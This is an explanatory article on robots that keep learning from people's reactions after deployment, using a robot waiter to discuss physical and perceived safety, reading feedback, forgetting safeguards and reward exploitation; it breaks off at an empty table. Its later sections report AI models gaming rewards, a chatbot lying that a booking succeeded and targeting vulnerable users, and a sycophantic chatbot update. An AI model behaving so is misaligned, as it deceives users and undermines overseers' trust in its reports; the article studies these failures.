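# Keeping robots safe and appropriate while they learn from the people around them

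## What it means for a robot to keep learning among people

Service robots work among people who did not choose to operate them, such as diners, shoppers, patients and children. The makers of most such robots train the software in advance and then freeze it. Some robots, though, keep learning after they start work, which roboticists call online learning. They learn partly from how the people around them react, correct them or take over the controls. While it learns, such a robot must not injure or alarm anyone, and it must fit the social norms of the place where it works.

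A robot waiter that carries drinks and plates, for example, has to choose how far from each table to stop. If it stops too far away, the customer has to get up to reach the glass, and if it comes too close, the customer leans back. *One Soy Latte for Daniel* (2024), a study of a robot waiter serving groups, had its robot approach from the side and stop at arm's length, which is a reasonable starting point. But customers differ, so the waiter in this example adjusts its distance to each of them based on their reactions, much as the robot in *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* did with 21 volunteers.

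### Policies, rewards and practice

A robot waiter acts according to its policy, a rule that uses what the robot senses (camera images, the distance to the table, the customer's posture) to determine what it does next (a wheel speed, a turn, a halt). The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing it.

A robot can learn a policy by imitation. People perform the task, engineers record it, and a training program adjusts the network until its outputs match the recording. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) describes plain copying as stable and low-effort, since nobody has to score the results. But it also notes that the robot soon encounters situations the demonstrator never showed, and that in tasks with physical contact, a small position error can then become a large force error. Recordings of skilled waiters, for example, rarely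 show how to recover after nudging a chair.

Reinforcement learning needs a score, called a reward, which designers define and the robot receives after acting. For example, the reward might be +1 when the customer takes the glass comfortably and −1 when the customer leans away. The training program then shifts the policy towards actions with a higher expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. What the robot learns therefore depends on what the reward measures. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their robots a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for everything else. A robot waiter trained only on that reward would score the same for a smooth delivery and for one that made the customer flinch.

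To find out which actions are rewarded, the robot must sometimes try one whose result it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration. A robot waiter that always stops 90 centimetres away will never discover that a regular with a bad shoulder would like it to stop at 60. Exploration hurts nobody in a simulator, a computer model of the restaurant and its customers, but what the robot learns there is only as good as the programmers' assumptions about how diners move and react.

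### The fast loop and the slow loop

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, distinguish two loops by time scale. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot repeatedly senses and acts under a fixed policy. In the slow loop, a training program uses accumulated experience to make a lasting change to the policy, called an update. They put the slow loop at hours to months, but a robot waiter that updated its policy after every table would complete it in minutes.

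Suppose a customer says "too close" and the robot waiter rolls back 20 centimetres. It has responded in the fast loop, without changing its policy. If it also stops 20 centimetres further out when that customer returns on Friday, it has updated its policy. Any collision happens in the fast loop, but an update from three weeks earlier may have caused it, so the robot needs both an emergency stop and a check on updates.

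Recent work has sped up the slow loop considerably. Wang and colleagues ran one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots, pooled the robots' experience with data from occasional moments when a person took over, and sent a revised policy back to the robots at intervals. This typically required only a few hours of real interaction, and the policy reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks, including brewing tea and restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes experiments with up to 96 robots. People supplied demonstrations and corrections at the start; after that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The policy learned to imitate the robots' successful attempts, with extra weight on stretches that resembled the seconds before a failure. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

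Nguyen and colleagues also define a goal for the slow loop. They score each update by the useful work the robot does before the next one, minus a penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify and another for abilities the robot has lost. The goal is to maximize the discounted sum of these scores over the robot's life while keeping it within a set of safe states at every step. Because safety is a condition rather than a term in the sum, no amount of quick service can make up for leaving the safe set. The formula does not specify what belongs in that set, and this is hard to settle for a waiter because "safe" has several meanings.

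### Physical safety, perceived safety and manners

Physical safety, the absence of injury, can fail even when everybody feels at ease and the robot does nothing rude. Suppose a robot waiter leaves the kitchen with a bowl of hot soup, moving at a modest speed along its usual route, and nobody pays it much attention. A boy walking towards it glances back over his shoulder, keeps going and collides with it, and the soup scalds his arm. Much the same happened on 14 November 2026 in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). The child suffered second-degree burns. His guardian said the robot should have had covers or spill guards, and should have carried hot dishes lower down.

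Later the robot waiter brings coffee. The aisle leaves only one way in, so it drives straight towards the customer, as a human waiter would have to. Reliable brakes stop it at arm's length, and there was never any danger of contact, but the customer still grips the table. *One Soy Latte for Daniel* cites research in which people found a frontal approach uncomfortable, even threatening. The robot has failed on perceived safety, the customer's own sense of being out of danger. Surprise can reduce perceived safety, as closeness can. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026), which tested a robot on waiter tasks, gives feeling anxious and finding the robot's behaviour unexpected as its two examples of a bad impression. This is a problem for a robot that learns, because its behaviour changes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) argue in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that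 people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour if they are to use it. A waiter that stops 90 centimetres away on Monday and 60 on Thursday is harder to predict, even if 60 is the better distance.

*When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, describes a waiter who clears a plate at the end of a meal while the customer is still eating from it. The customer is annoyed but not in danger or afraid, so the failure is one of social appropriateness. The paper identifies the cues that a robot might miss, such as a refusing hand or a customer reaching for a fork. Topping up wine, touching a shoulder and moving someone's coat off a chair raise the same problem.

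A speed limit makes a collision milder but does not affect the plate. The difference matters even more for learning. Customers show discomfort and annoyance all evening, so a waiter can learn a good deal about comfort and manners from their reactions, but they show almost no sign of an injury that has not happened yet. If the robot in Pocheon had been learning from faces, it would have seen no warning in the boy's face, because he was looking the other way.

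### Whether a working robot should learn at all

The simplest safeguard is to stop the slow loop: the makers train the waiter, test it, freeze it, and take it back to the workshop if it needs to change. Suppose that a frozen waiter makes 30,000 approaches without touching anyone. Its makers can then claim, with 95% confidence, that it touches someone less than about once in 10,000 approaches (the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials), provided that later approaches resemble the tested ones. Once an update changes the policy, those results no longer describe the robot in the restaurant. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. The tolerable rate of serious error among people is far lower. Only long test campaigns can establish that a robot meets it, and a policy that changes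 every few hours can't be tested for that long. Freezing lets evidence build up about one policy, but no test covers every customer and every chair, so defenders of freezing overstate the case when they say, as they sometimes do, that a fixed policy can be tested exhaustively.

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls for separate methods of assuring "learned" AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, and "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. Engineers can do the safety work for learned AI as part of design and validation, the agency says in a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. It warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile, in words quoted by Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. European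 law permits safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires a third party to assess them. The rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue the opposite in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. They would reply to the 30,000 approaches that the proviso fails, because later approaches do not resemble the tested ones. They give four reasons, which apply easily to a restaurant. First, the robot's own behaviour changes people, as when customers used to a distant waiter start reaching out to meet it. Second, conditions drift for outside reasons, as when wheels wear or winter coats fill the aisles. Third, goals shift, perhaps because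 a new manager wants faster service. Fourth, situations arise that nobody trained the robot for. On this view, it is also uncertain how well a frozen policy will work after a year, and a frozen policy cannot correct itself.

Their demonstration uses a simulated pendulum that rusts. A program must swing a rod upright and hold it there while friction at the joint grows. One version keeps learning throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Behdin and colleagues save its policy every 30,000 steps and run the saved copies without further learning. On a pendulum without rust, the saved copies do as well as the learner once it has converged. With rust they fall behind, because a policy from the low-friction period never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff joint requires. The pattern held across 30 runs. This is clean evidence that a fixed policy can fail as conditions change, but the simulation includes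 no bystanders and computes the reward exactly. Their successes from working systems also come from settings where an error does little harm, such as a code-completion tool making a poor suggestion or a ride service sending a less suitable driver.

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to deployments with a reward signal that can be trusted, and they concede that a vacuum robot in a home gets only sporadic feedback. If the robot waiter relies on reading faces, its feedback may also be wrong. In *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Gunes and Churamani (2023) found that models trained on public face datasets gave labels such as "surprise" and "negative valence" (roughly, displeasure) to people who were concentrating on a task. A waiter with such a model could mistake a customer studying the menu for an unhappy one and back away. Even a rising score is ambiguous. The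 2026 survey on human-robot interaction warns that a policy that improves on a fixed reward may simply have adapted to a person who has adapted to it.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as legitimate learning, but object to people outside the system deciding when it happens. Defenders of freezing eventually have to replace a policy that no longer works well. The two sides still have to settle how much checking a new policy must pass before a robot uses it with customers. The riskiest option is an unsupervised update, which takes effect before any person or independent test has examined it.

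A long trial in working restaurants could settle much of this. Some robot waiters would run a frozen policy, replaced every few months with a tested one, while others would keep updating in use. Observers would count injuries, near misses and complaints, and their records would not feed into the reward. The trial would favor continued learning if incidents rose more among the frozen robots between replacements than among the others after updates. It would have to report the worst weeks as well as the average. It would also have to score the three kinds of safety separately, because the answer may well differ among them. Learning on the job suits personal preferences about distance, but probably not braking for a child. The fleet results do not fill this gap, because they measure finished tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also bases each success rate on 120 trials, which could not rule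 out a harm rate of one in 50 even if no harm occurred.

### Acceptable from the first customer

Both camps must consider how a robot treats people while it is still learning, which long-run averages can obscure. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards over time, so a waiter can score very well despite a dreadful first week, even though that week's customers don't benefit from the later improvement. According to the survey, the need to learn from few samples becomes an ethical constraint in this field because every sample is a physical interaction with a human body.

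Trial and error alone is poorly suited to meeting the requirement. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out that a robot that learns only from results, with no model of what its actions lead to, cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The waiter, for example, would learn not to spill hot soup only after spilling it or something similar.

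A business's legal duty to keep customers safe also applies on each visit, even if its robot is still learning. In March 2024, a delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou, China, knocked down a running child under four and split the skin at his eyebrow. A court found that the restaurant had not shown that it met its duty to keep customers safe and that the child's guardian was also at fault, and it made the restaurant bear half the loss. 方 (2026) recounts the case in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, an article for the *People's Daily*.

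So the waiter needs a decent policy, learned from imitation, simulation or both, before it starts work, and it needs limits on what it may try afterwards. For example, it might explore stopping distances between 70 and 110 centimetres if nearly all customers find that whole range tolerable. The robot can then learn the best distance for each person while keeping even its wrong guesses acceptable.

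## How people's reactions become changes in behaviour

To learn how much room each customer wants, the robot waiter needs a program that turns the customer's reactions into changes in its policy. The program must sense a reaction, interpret it, work out which of the robot's actions caused it, and decide how far to change the policy. A mistake at any one of these steps can teach the robot the wrong thing.

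### From a reaction to an update

Suppose the waiter stops 80 centimetres from a customer and puts down her coffee, and she leans back. The robot's sensors first have to detect this movement, which they can't do if the designers guessed wrongly about where people show their feelings. Gunes and Churamani describe a study in which 30 people played a memory game with a heart-rate sensor on the chest and a muscle sensor on the forearm they played with. When the game got hard, the players tensed their other hand, which lay in their lap without a sensor. The researchers tried several machine-learning methods on the signals they had recorded, but the results were poor. A waiter that films only faces would similarly miss a hand gripping the table.

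Next the program has to interpret the movement. A diner who leans back as the robot waiter approaches may be showing that it is too close. *When Exceptions are the Norm* lists the same movement as a sign that the diner has finished and the waiter may take the plate. The program can't tell which is meant unless it also checks whether there is food left. The paper also describes a smile that comes only after the waiter has picked up the plate. The robot can learn from that smile for next time, but can't use it to decide whether to take the plate.

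The program then has to work out which action caused the reaction. In the last few seconds the waiter has turned, approached, stopped and set down a cup. A designer might give the latest action full credit, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter. This allows for slow reactions, but not for causes that have nothing to do with the robot. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale, describes a video of a woman playing a computer game with an automated partner. The woman suddenly looks confused and upset because she has just lost a life in the game, but a program that used only her face would attribute her reaction to the partner.

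Finally, the program sets the size of the change. If each reaction moves the stopping distance by 2 centimetres, one misreading hardly matters, but a customer who wants 20 centimetres more room needs ten visits to get it. If each reaction moves it by 20 centimetres, a single "too close" is enough, but a sneeze mistaken for a reaction changes the distance just as much.

### What each kind of feedback can teach

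People give explicit feedback on purpose, as when a customer presses a button or says "too close". They give implicit feedback, such as a frown, without meaning to teach the robot anything. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, also distinguish feedback that grades a past action from feedback that guides the next one. A robot waiter that gets a thumbs-down can learn that it stopped in a bad place, but not whether it was too near or too far. If the customer says "a bit further back", it can also learn which way to move.

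| Feedback | What the robot can learn from it | How the robot can misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or button press | How good the person thought the behaviour was | It takes silence from a busy person as a verdict |
| Spoken comment | What was wrong, and often which way to change | It takes sarcasm literally |
| Facial expression | Possible pleasure or discomfort, at no effort to the person | It credits its own action with an expression that something else caused |
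| Physical push | A better position or path | It takes an accidental part of the push as a wish |
| Choice between two behaviours | Which of the two the person prefers | It takes the less bad option as a good one |

People don't rate robots evenly. Akalin and Loutfi report that human teachers praise more than they punish, and that they give less feedback as training goes on because they get bored or tired. A robot waiter that relies on complaints will therefore learn of few of its mistakes, and of fewer each week. People give even less feedback when they have something else to do. When Candon had people play a game alongside a small humanoid robot and rate its help by pressing a button, they were too busy playing to press it much. She had the robot remind them to give feedback. People felt better about their feedback when the robot said "we can be a better team" rather than "I can be a better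 teammate", but they did not give more of it.

Speech carries more detail, but transcribing it can lose the meaning. As Candon told AIhub, "good job, robot" means something different in a sarcastic voice. She is not sure that speech is wholly explicit feedback, since people choose their words but often not their tone.

### How well programs can read faces

Diners make faces without being asked, so a program that could read those faces reliably would solve the problem of scarce ratings. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) trained programs to tell from a viewer's face whether the viewer was reacting to a failure. They showed 30 people short videos in which a person failed at something, a robot failed at something, or nothing went wrong, and got usable face recordings from 25 of them. When tested on people it had not trained on, the best program using an ordinary webcam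 was right 61% of the time, and the best program using a neckband with two infrared cameras that film the chin and cheeks was right 66% of the time. About 58% of the recorded frames came from videos in which nothing went wrong, so a program that always answered "nothing wrong" would have scored nearly as well as the webcam program.

Accuracy rose to 79% with the webcam and 85% with the neckband when the program was trained on 5% of a viewer's own recordings and tested on the rest. This suggests that a robot waiter could learn to read its regular customers. However, Parreira and colleagues picked the 5% at random, so some training and test moments may have come from the same few seconds of one reaction. A regular customer would probably be harder to read on a different evening, in different light and while chatting to a friend.

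Context helps programs infer people's preferences from their reactions. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) describes an experiment in which 194 people played two online games with a partner that helped early in one game and late in the other. Candon then trained programs to predict which partner each player preferred, and scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Guessing in proportion to the real answers scored 0.33. The best type of program scored 0.50 from the players' questionnaire answers alone, 0.56 when it also had their facial and head movements, and 0.60 when it also had a record of what happened in the game. The facial and head movements improved the predictions, but by less than the questionnaire answers did.

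People's facial reactions also change as they get used to a robot. Candon measured the facial movements of 72 people over six games with a robot. They reacted less when the robot came over to help in the last two games than in the middle two. The robot had changed its strategy by then, which could explain the drop. But even while its strategy stayed the same, people reacted more to its first visit than to its sixth. A robot waiter that learned to recognise displeasure from the faces of first-time customers could mistake its regulars' calmer faces for contentment.

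*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a program that decoded people's brain signals, rather than their facial expressions, into a frequent reward for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned much better than one with only a sparse reward, and about as well as one with a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand. Implicit signals can evidently be good enough to teach a skill. But restaurants won't fit diners with brain sensors, so a robot waiter would still have to rely on cameras, which make errors.

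### Random errors and one-sided errors

Whether those errors are biased in one direction matters more than how many there are. Suppose that on each visit the waiter tries stopping 5 centimetres closer than its current setting. It then moves the setting 2 centimetres closer if the face reader outputs approval, or 2 centimetres further out if it outputs displeasure. One customer wants more room and looks displeased every time, so with a perfect reader the setting moves out by 2 centimetres a visit.

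If the reader is wrong at random 30% of the time, the average movement is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 centimetres a visit, or 40% of the full 2 centimetres. The waiter still moves the right way on average, but any single step may be wrong, and it needs about 25 visits rather than ten to give the customer another 20 centimetres. It takes about 21 readings for their average to be two standard errors from zero, a common rough test that a result is not just luck. Random errors therefore slow learning, but they average out over enough visits.

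Learning slowly over many visits doesn't help if the program mistakes neutral faces for approval. Suppose another customer is comfortable at the current setting of 90 centimetres. When the waiter tries 85, she frowns one time in five and otherwise politely shows nothing. A program that ignored neutral faces would move the waiter outwards by an average of 0.4 centimetres a visit. The faulty program would change the distance by 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2 centimetres, bringing the waiter closer. If her frowns stayed that rare, the waiter would be at 60 centimetres after 25 visits. It would stop moving closer only at a distance where she frowned half the time. More visits would only reinforce the mistake, which is how small errors build up over many updates.

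The designers could fix this fault by making the waiter alternate closer trials with more distant ones. If the customer never frowns at the distant trials, false approval moves the setting outwards by 2 centimetres on each distant trial and inwards by an average of 1.2 centimetres on each closer one, so the waiter drifts away from her, as it should. Once the closer trials no longer bother her, the two movements cancel out. The fix works because the reader makes the same mistake in both directions. It would fail if, for example, the camera caught fewer frowns at close range.

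### The robot waiter and its 21 customers

McQuillin, Churamani and Gunes compared spoken and facial feedback on a physical robot in *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*. They first asked many people, in an online survey, to judge different ways for a robot waiter to position itself and move as it approached. They then used these judgements to pre-train the robot's reinforcement-learning program before it served any customers.

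Each of the 21 volunteers then interacted with four versions of the robot. One behaved at random, as a control. Another used the pre-trained policy and learned nothing further. A third updated its behaviour based on what the customer said, and the fourth based on the emotion it estimated from the customer's face. The supplement to *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* shows that the researchers recorded both speech and faces during four tasks with each version, even though only one version learned from speech and one from faces.

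The volunteers rated both learning versions as more enjoyable and sociable than the other two, and found their positioning more appropriate. They rated the version that learned from speech significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they said. Gunes and Churamani conclude from this that a robot with a task to do needs to take in explicit comments as well as read emotions.

The conclusion is plausible, but that rating is weak support for it. A robot that ignores words is bound to do badly on a question about adapting to what people said. A fairer test would ask customers afterwards how far away they had wanted the robot and compare their answers with the distance each version kept. People may also enjoy a robot that responds to them, whether or not it learns anything useful. A version that visibly reacted but kept its policy fixed would have separated the two effects. Four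 tasks per version are also too few to show what the policy would be like after a month with regular customers.

The study also did not combine speech and faces, which Gunes and Churamani think could improve results further. Candon has since built a program that learns how a person likes to make pizza by combining two other signals: the steps they take themselves and the buttons they press to rate the robot.

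Evidence on personalisation from other robots is mixed. Gunes and Churamani report that 20 people clearly preferred a wellbeing coach that kept adapting to them individually over one that followed a script and one that responded to emotion without getting to know them. But in another experiment they cite, people solved logic puzzles more efficiently with a robot tutor that varied its behaviour than with one that learned which kind of encouragement suited each person and settled on it. They also liked the varied tutor better. A customer's smile shows that she was pleased on that visit, but she may not want the same treatment every time.

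### Learning a preference from a push

When someone takes hold of a robot arm and moves it, they show it a better place to be. Suppose that an arm is carrying a cup over a table and the customer pushes it away from a water pitcher. A common way to learn from this assumes that the customer has a set of weights, θ*, for how much they care about each feature of the movement, such as its distance from the pitcher or its height. The robot doesn't know θ*, so it keeps a best guess, θₜ, and revises it after each push:

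θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αg, where g = ∇[R(x_H, θ) − R(x_R, θ)]

R is the reward for a position under the weights θ. The push moves the arm to x_H, and without it the arm would have gone to x_R. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that increases the difference between the two rewards fastest, and the learning rate, α, sets the size of the change. The rule therefore raises the reward for the position the person chose relative to the one the robot was heading for.

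If the reward is a weighted sum of features, g is the difference between the features of the two positions. If α is 0.02 and the push moves the cup from 10 to 25 centimetres away from the pitcher, the weight on distance rises by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3. But if the customer also lifts the cup 5 centimetres by accident, the weight on height rises by 0.1, and the robot learns a preference for holding the cup higher that the customer doesn't have.

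Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, set out to make this rule cope with clumsy teachers. They treat learning as a dynamical system, which is anything whose state changes from moment to moment by a fixed rule, like a marble in a bowl. The state here is the robot's guess, and the bottom of the bowl, where it ought to come to rest, is the person's true preference. Call the remaining error e = θ* − θₜ. An update brings the guess closer to the truth when

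α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0.

Here ‖g‖ is the length of g, and e · g is positive when g points towards the truth. The update has to point roughly the right way and must not be too long. With a single weight, the guess may overshoot, but the step has to be less than twice the error. If the true weight is 1 and the guess is 0.4, a step of 0.9 takes the guess to 1.3 and halves the error. A step of 1.5 takes it to 1.9, which is further off than 0.4. A customer who shoves too hard can cause steps that large, and the arm then swings between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

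Any push that satisfies the inequality will reduce the error, but real people may not push that way. The robot cannot check whether they do, because the inequality contains θ*, which it is still trying to learn. StROL addresses this before the robot interacts with anyone. Designers specify which preferences are likely and how unsteadily people push. A program then simulates people who fit this description and trains a neural network to add a correction to g, so that as many of the simulated pushes as possible satisfy the inequality. None of this limits where the arm may go while the robot is learning, so it does not protect against collisions.

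In simulation, StROL clearly beat the earlier methods when the simulated people resembled the ones it had trained on. When they wanted something the designers had not expected, it did about as well as the others. Mehta and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher, one of which called for preferences outside StROL's training. They compared StROL with a method that changes one weight at a time and another that ignores any push it can't explain. With StROL, people spent less time correcting the arm, the arm learned a path closer to the ideal one, and people found the arm more intuitive to teach.

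These are good results for a small study, but its participants had an easier job than the waiter's customers. The arm showed them the ideal path before each task, so they knew exactly what to teach, and the preference was one the researchers had assigned. The arm also started afresh in every trial. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn a preference quickly, but it did not test whether the robot can safely apply that preference on the next visit.

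Mehta and colleagues also warn that if the correction is too strong, it biases the robot towards the preferences its designers expected and stops people from teaching it anything else. A robot waiter whose designers expected everyone to want it 80 to 100 centimetres away could keep returning to that distance, however often the regular with the bad shoulder pulled it closer.

### What a missing correction means

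Many programs also learn from the corrections that people don't make, by treating silence as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people. Each supervised an arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab it at any time. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Some arms moved legibly, exaggerating their direction early on so that a watcher could guess the target. Others took the shortest path or at first headed for the wrong hole. The arm followed a script, although the participants thought it was learning from them.

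People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent arm's mistakes and 11.3% of the incompetent arm's. They needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent arm's good attempts and 2.0% of the incompetent arm's. Wang and colleagues report the opposite of what they had expected, which was that people would trust the competent arm and so correct it late and miss more of its mistakes. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legible movement made no significant difference to how accurately people judged when to step in. Harder pushes were only weakly associated with greater precision, so a robot shouldn't take force as a sign that someone knows exactly what they want.

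However, the published figures are inconsistent. The paper also reports that mistakes made up 4.1% of the attempts that people left alone with the incompetent arm, and 7.1% with the competent one. But the incompetent arm was set to make 48 mistakes per person. If people missed 11.3% of them, they let through about five mistakes alongside some 16 good attempts, so mistakes made up roughly a quarter of the attempts they left alone. Swapping the labels of the two groups brings the figures close to agreement, at about 4% and 9%, and would also mean that the researchers' original expectation was right. Until somebody resolves this, it is safer to conclude only that a robot's competence changes how people correct it, not in which direction.

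Even if people were equally watchful with every robot, silence would be weaker evidence of good behaviour from a robot that makes more mistakes. Suppose that customers always let one mistake in ten pass and never object to good behaviour. If a robot waiter makes 20 mistakes in 100 approaches, 82 approaches draw no complaint, and two of those (about 2%) were mistakes. If it makes 80 mistakes, 28 approaches draw no complaint, and eight of those (about 29%) were mistakes. Silence is therefore least reliable as a sign of approval when a waiter is new and makes the most mistakes.

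## What goes wrong when updates run unsupervised

A robot waiter can read every customer's reaction correctly and still change for the worse. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat a newly trained policy as a candidate that needs validation before release. Unsupervised updates skip this validation, so each one builds on the last one's errors. Each change may look sensible because it makes deliveries slightly faster or customers slightly happier, but together the changes can produce a robot that nobody would have approved.

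### Forgetting a safeguard that is rarely needed

A neural network stores all its abilities in one shared set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit recent experience, which can overwrite abilities that the robot hasn't used recently. Researchers call this forgetting. If no child has run in front of a robot waiter for a month, training on that month's data could weaken its ability to brake for one.

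Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on physical robot arms. They trained a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, on five single-arm tasks one after another. Their figures imply that the robot averaged about 99 points out of 100 on the first four tasks just after learning each one, but 18 after learning the fifth. Its final score on the second task was zero.

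Replay, which mixes stored recordings of old tasks into the new training, brought the final average over all five tasks to 97.2. Storing 2% of the recordings was enough to prevent any average loss. But replay protects only what is stored. If ten of a robot waiter's 10,000 recordings show it braking for a child, a random 2% sample has about an 82% chance of containing none of them. Zhu and colleagues gave each task an equal share of the store, so designers could protect the braking by treating it as a separate task.

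Forgetting was milder in the simulated tests of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). With 2% replay, large pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of success on old tasks, while small networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Without replay, even a large model lost about 70 points on one set of tasks. A little retraining restored the lost skills. That is reassuring for a job like packing boxes, where somebody soon notices the failures, but a robot waiter that has forgotten how to brake may cause a collision before anyone knows it needs retraining.

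These experiments measured skills, but *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot also forgets a safety limit. A simulated arm had to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. The limit never changed, but an arm trained with a standard safe-learning method tipped the mug more often when the task switched from a faucet to a button, and again when the button task returned. Another method, which penalised tipping and also protected weights that had mattered earlier, avoided these spikes, but its average success rate was only 14%, against 85% for the standard method, so the arm was safer partly because it got so little done.

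Nguyen and colleagues warn that an update can improve overall performance while removing a rarely used behaviour that is critical for safety. They know of no humanoid robot whose software explicitly prevents this. Suppose a robot waiter makes 10,000 deliveries before an update and 10,000 after, and a child runs into its path ten times in each period. The old policy completes 9,000 deliveries (90%) and brakes for all ten children. The new policy completes 9,200 (92%) and brakes for none. Had it also braked for the children and completed those ten deliveries, its success rate would have been 92.1%. Chance alone typically moves a rate measured over 10,000 deliveries by about 0.3 points, so nobody could spot the 0.1-point difference. A test of 1,000 random deliveries would have a 37% chance of including no running child.

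A robot waiter's average success rate may rise because an update has removed a safeguard, such as braking hard for children. If the old policy also braked for handbags and swinging coats, some deliveries will have taken too long and counted as failures, so an update that stops the braking altogether would look like progress. One warning sign is that the robot brakes hard much less often although just as many children visit the restaurant.

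### Earning approval without doing the job

Training increases whatever the reward measures, which may not be what the robot's owners want. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm whose task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A program called Robometer estimated from camera images how likely each attempt was to have succeeded, and this estimate was the reward. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so it scored far higher than an ordinary failed attempt.

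Luo and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Training with rewards from Robometer raised success on the arm from 10.8% to 17.5%, but a bad habit also carried over from simulation, and wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. When the reward instead came from the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened, success reached 20.0% and wrong-drawer openings stayed at about 10%.

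Engineers usually check that a reward program scores successes above failures and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer, one such program, passed both checks. In simulation, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, mostly because the failures were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, and guessing would give 50%.

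The mathematics shows why both outcomes grew. If training maximises the reward but also penalises moving away from the old policy, the ideal result changes how often each outcome occurs according to

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β),

where a smaller β means a weaker pull towards the old policy. Suppose that a camera program scores a drink at the right table 0.8, a drink at the wrong table 0.75 and a drink that never arrives 0.1. The waiter starts with shares of 20%, 15% and 65%. If β is 1, the shares become about 30%, 21% and 49%. If β is 0.25, they become 55%, 34% and 11%. Success has nearly tripled, but a third of the drinks now go to the wrong table.

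Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before any training, which of three block arrangements would lead a simulated arm to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The sign to look for is therefore one kind of failure becoming more common while failures overall become rarer.

People can also reward the wrong thing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. In one setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the users could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error lowered its approval. In another, only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise those users from their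 background and encouraged the behaviour in them, while treating everyone else properly. Tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change. A robot waiter that learns from customers' smiles could similarly skip any task they never see, such as checking an order against a list of allergies.

This has also happened with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o chatbot combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A small trial with users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Within days it had to restore an earlier version. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is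 an early assessment, but the case shows that harmful updates can get past human reviewers too.

### The misevolution study

Some software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, also improve themselves from experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term misevolution for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They tested four things an agent can change: its language model, its memory of past cases, the tools it writes for itself, and its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to do a job.

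| What changed | What the agents did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
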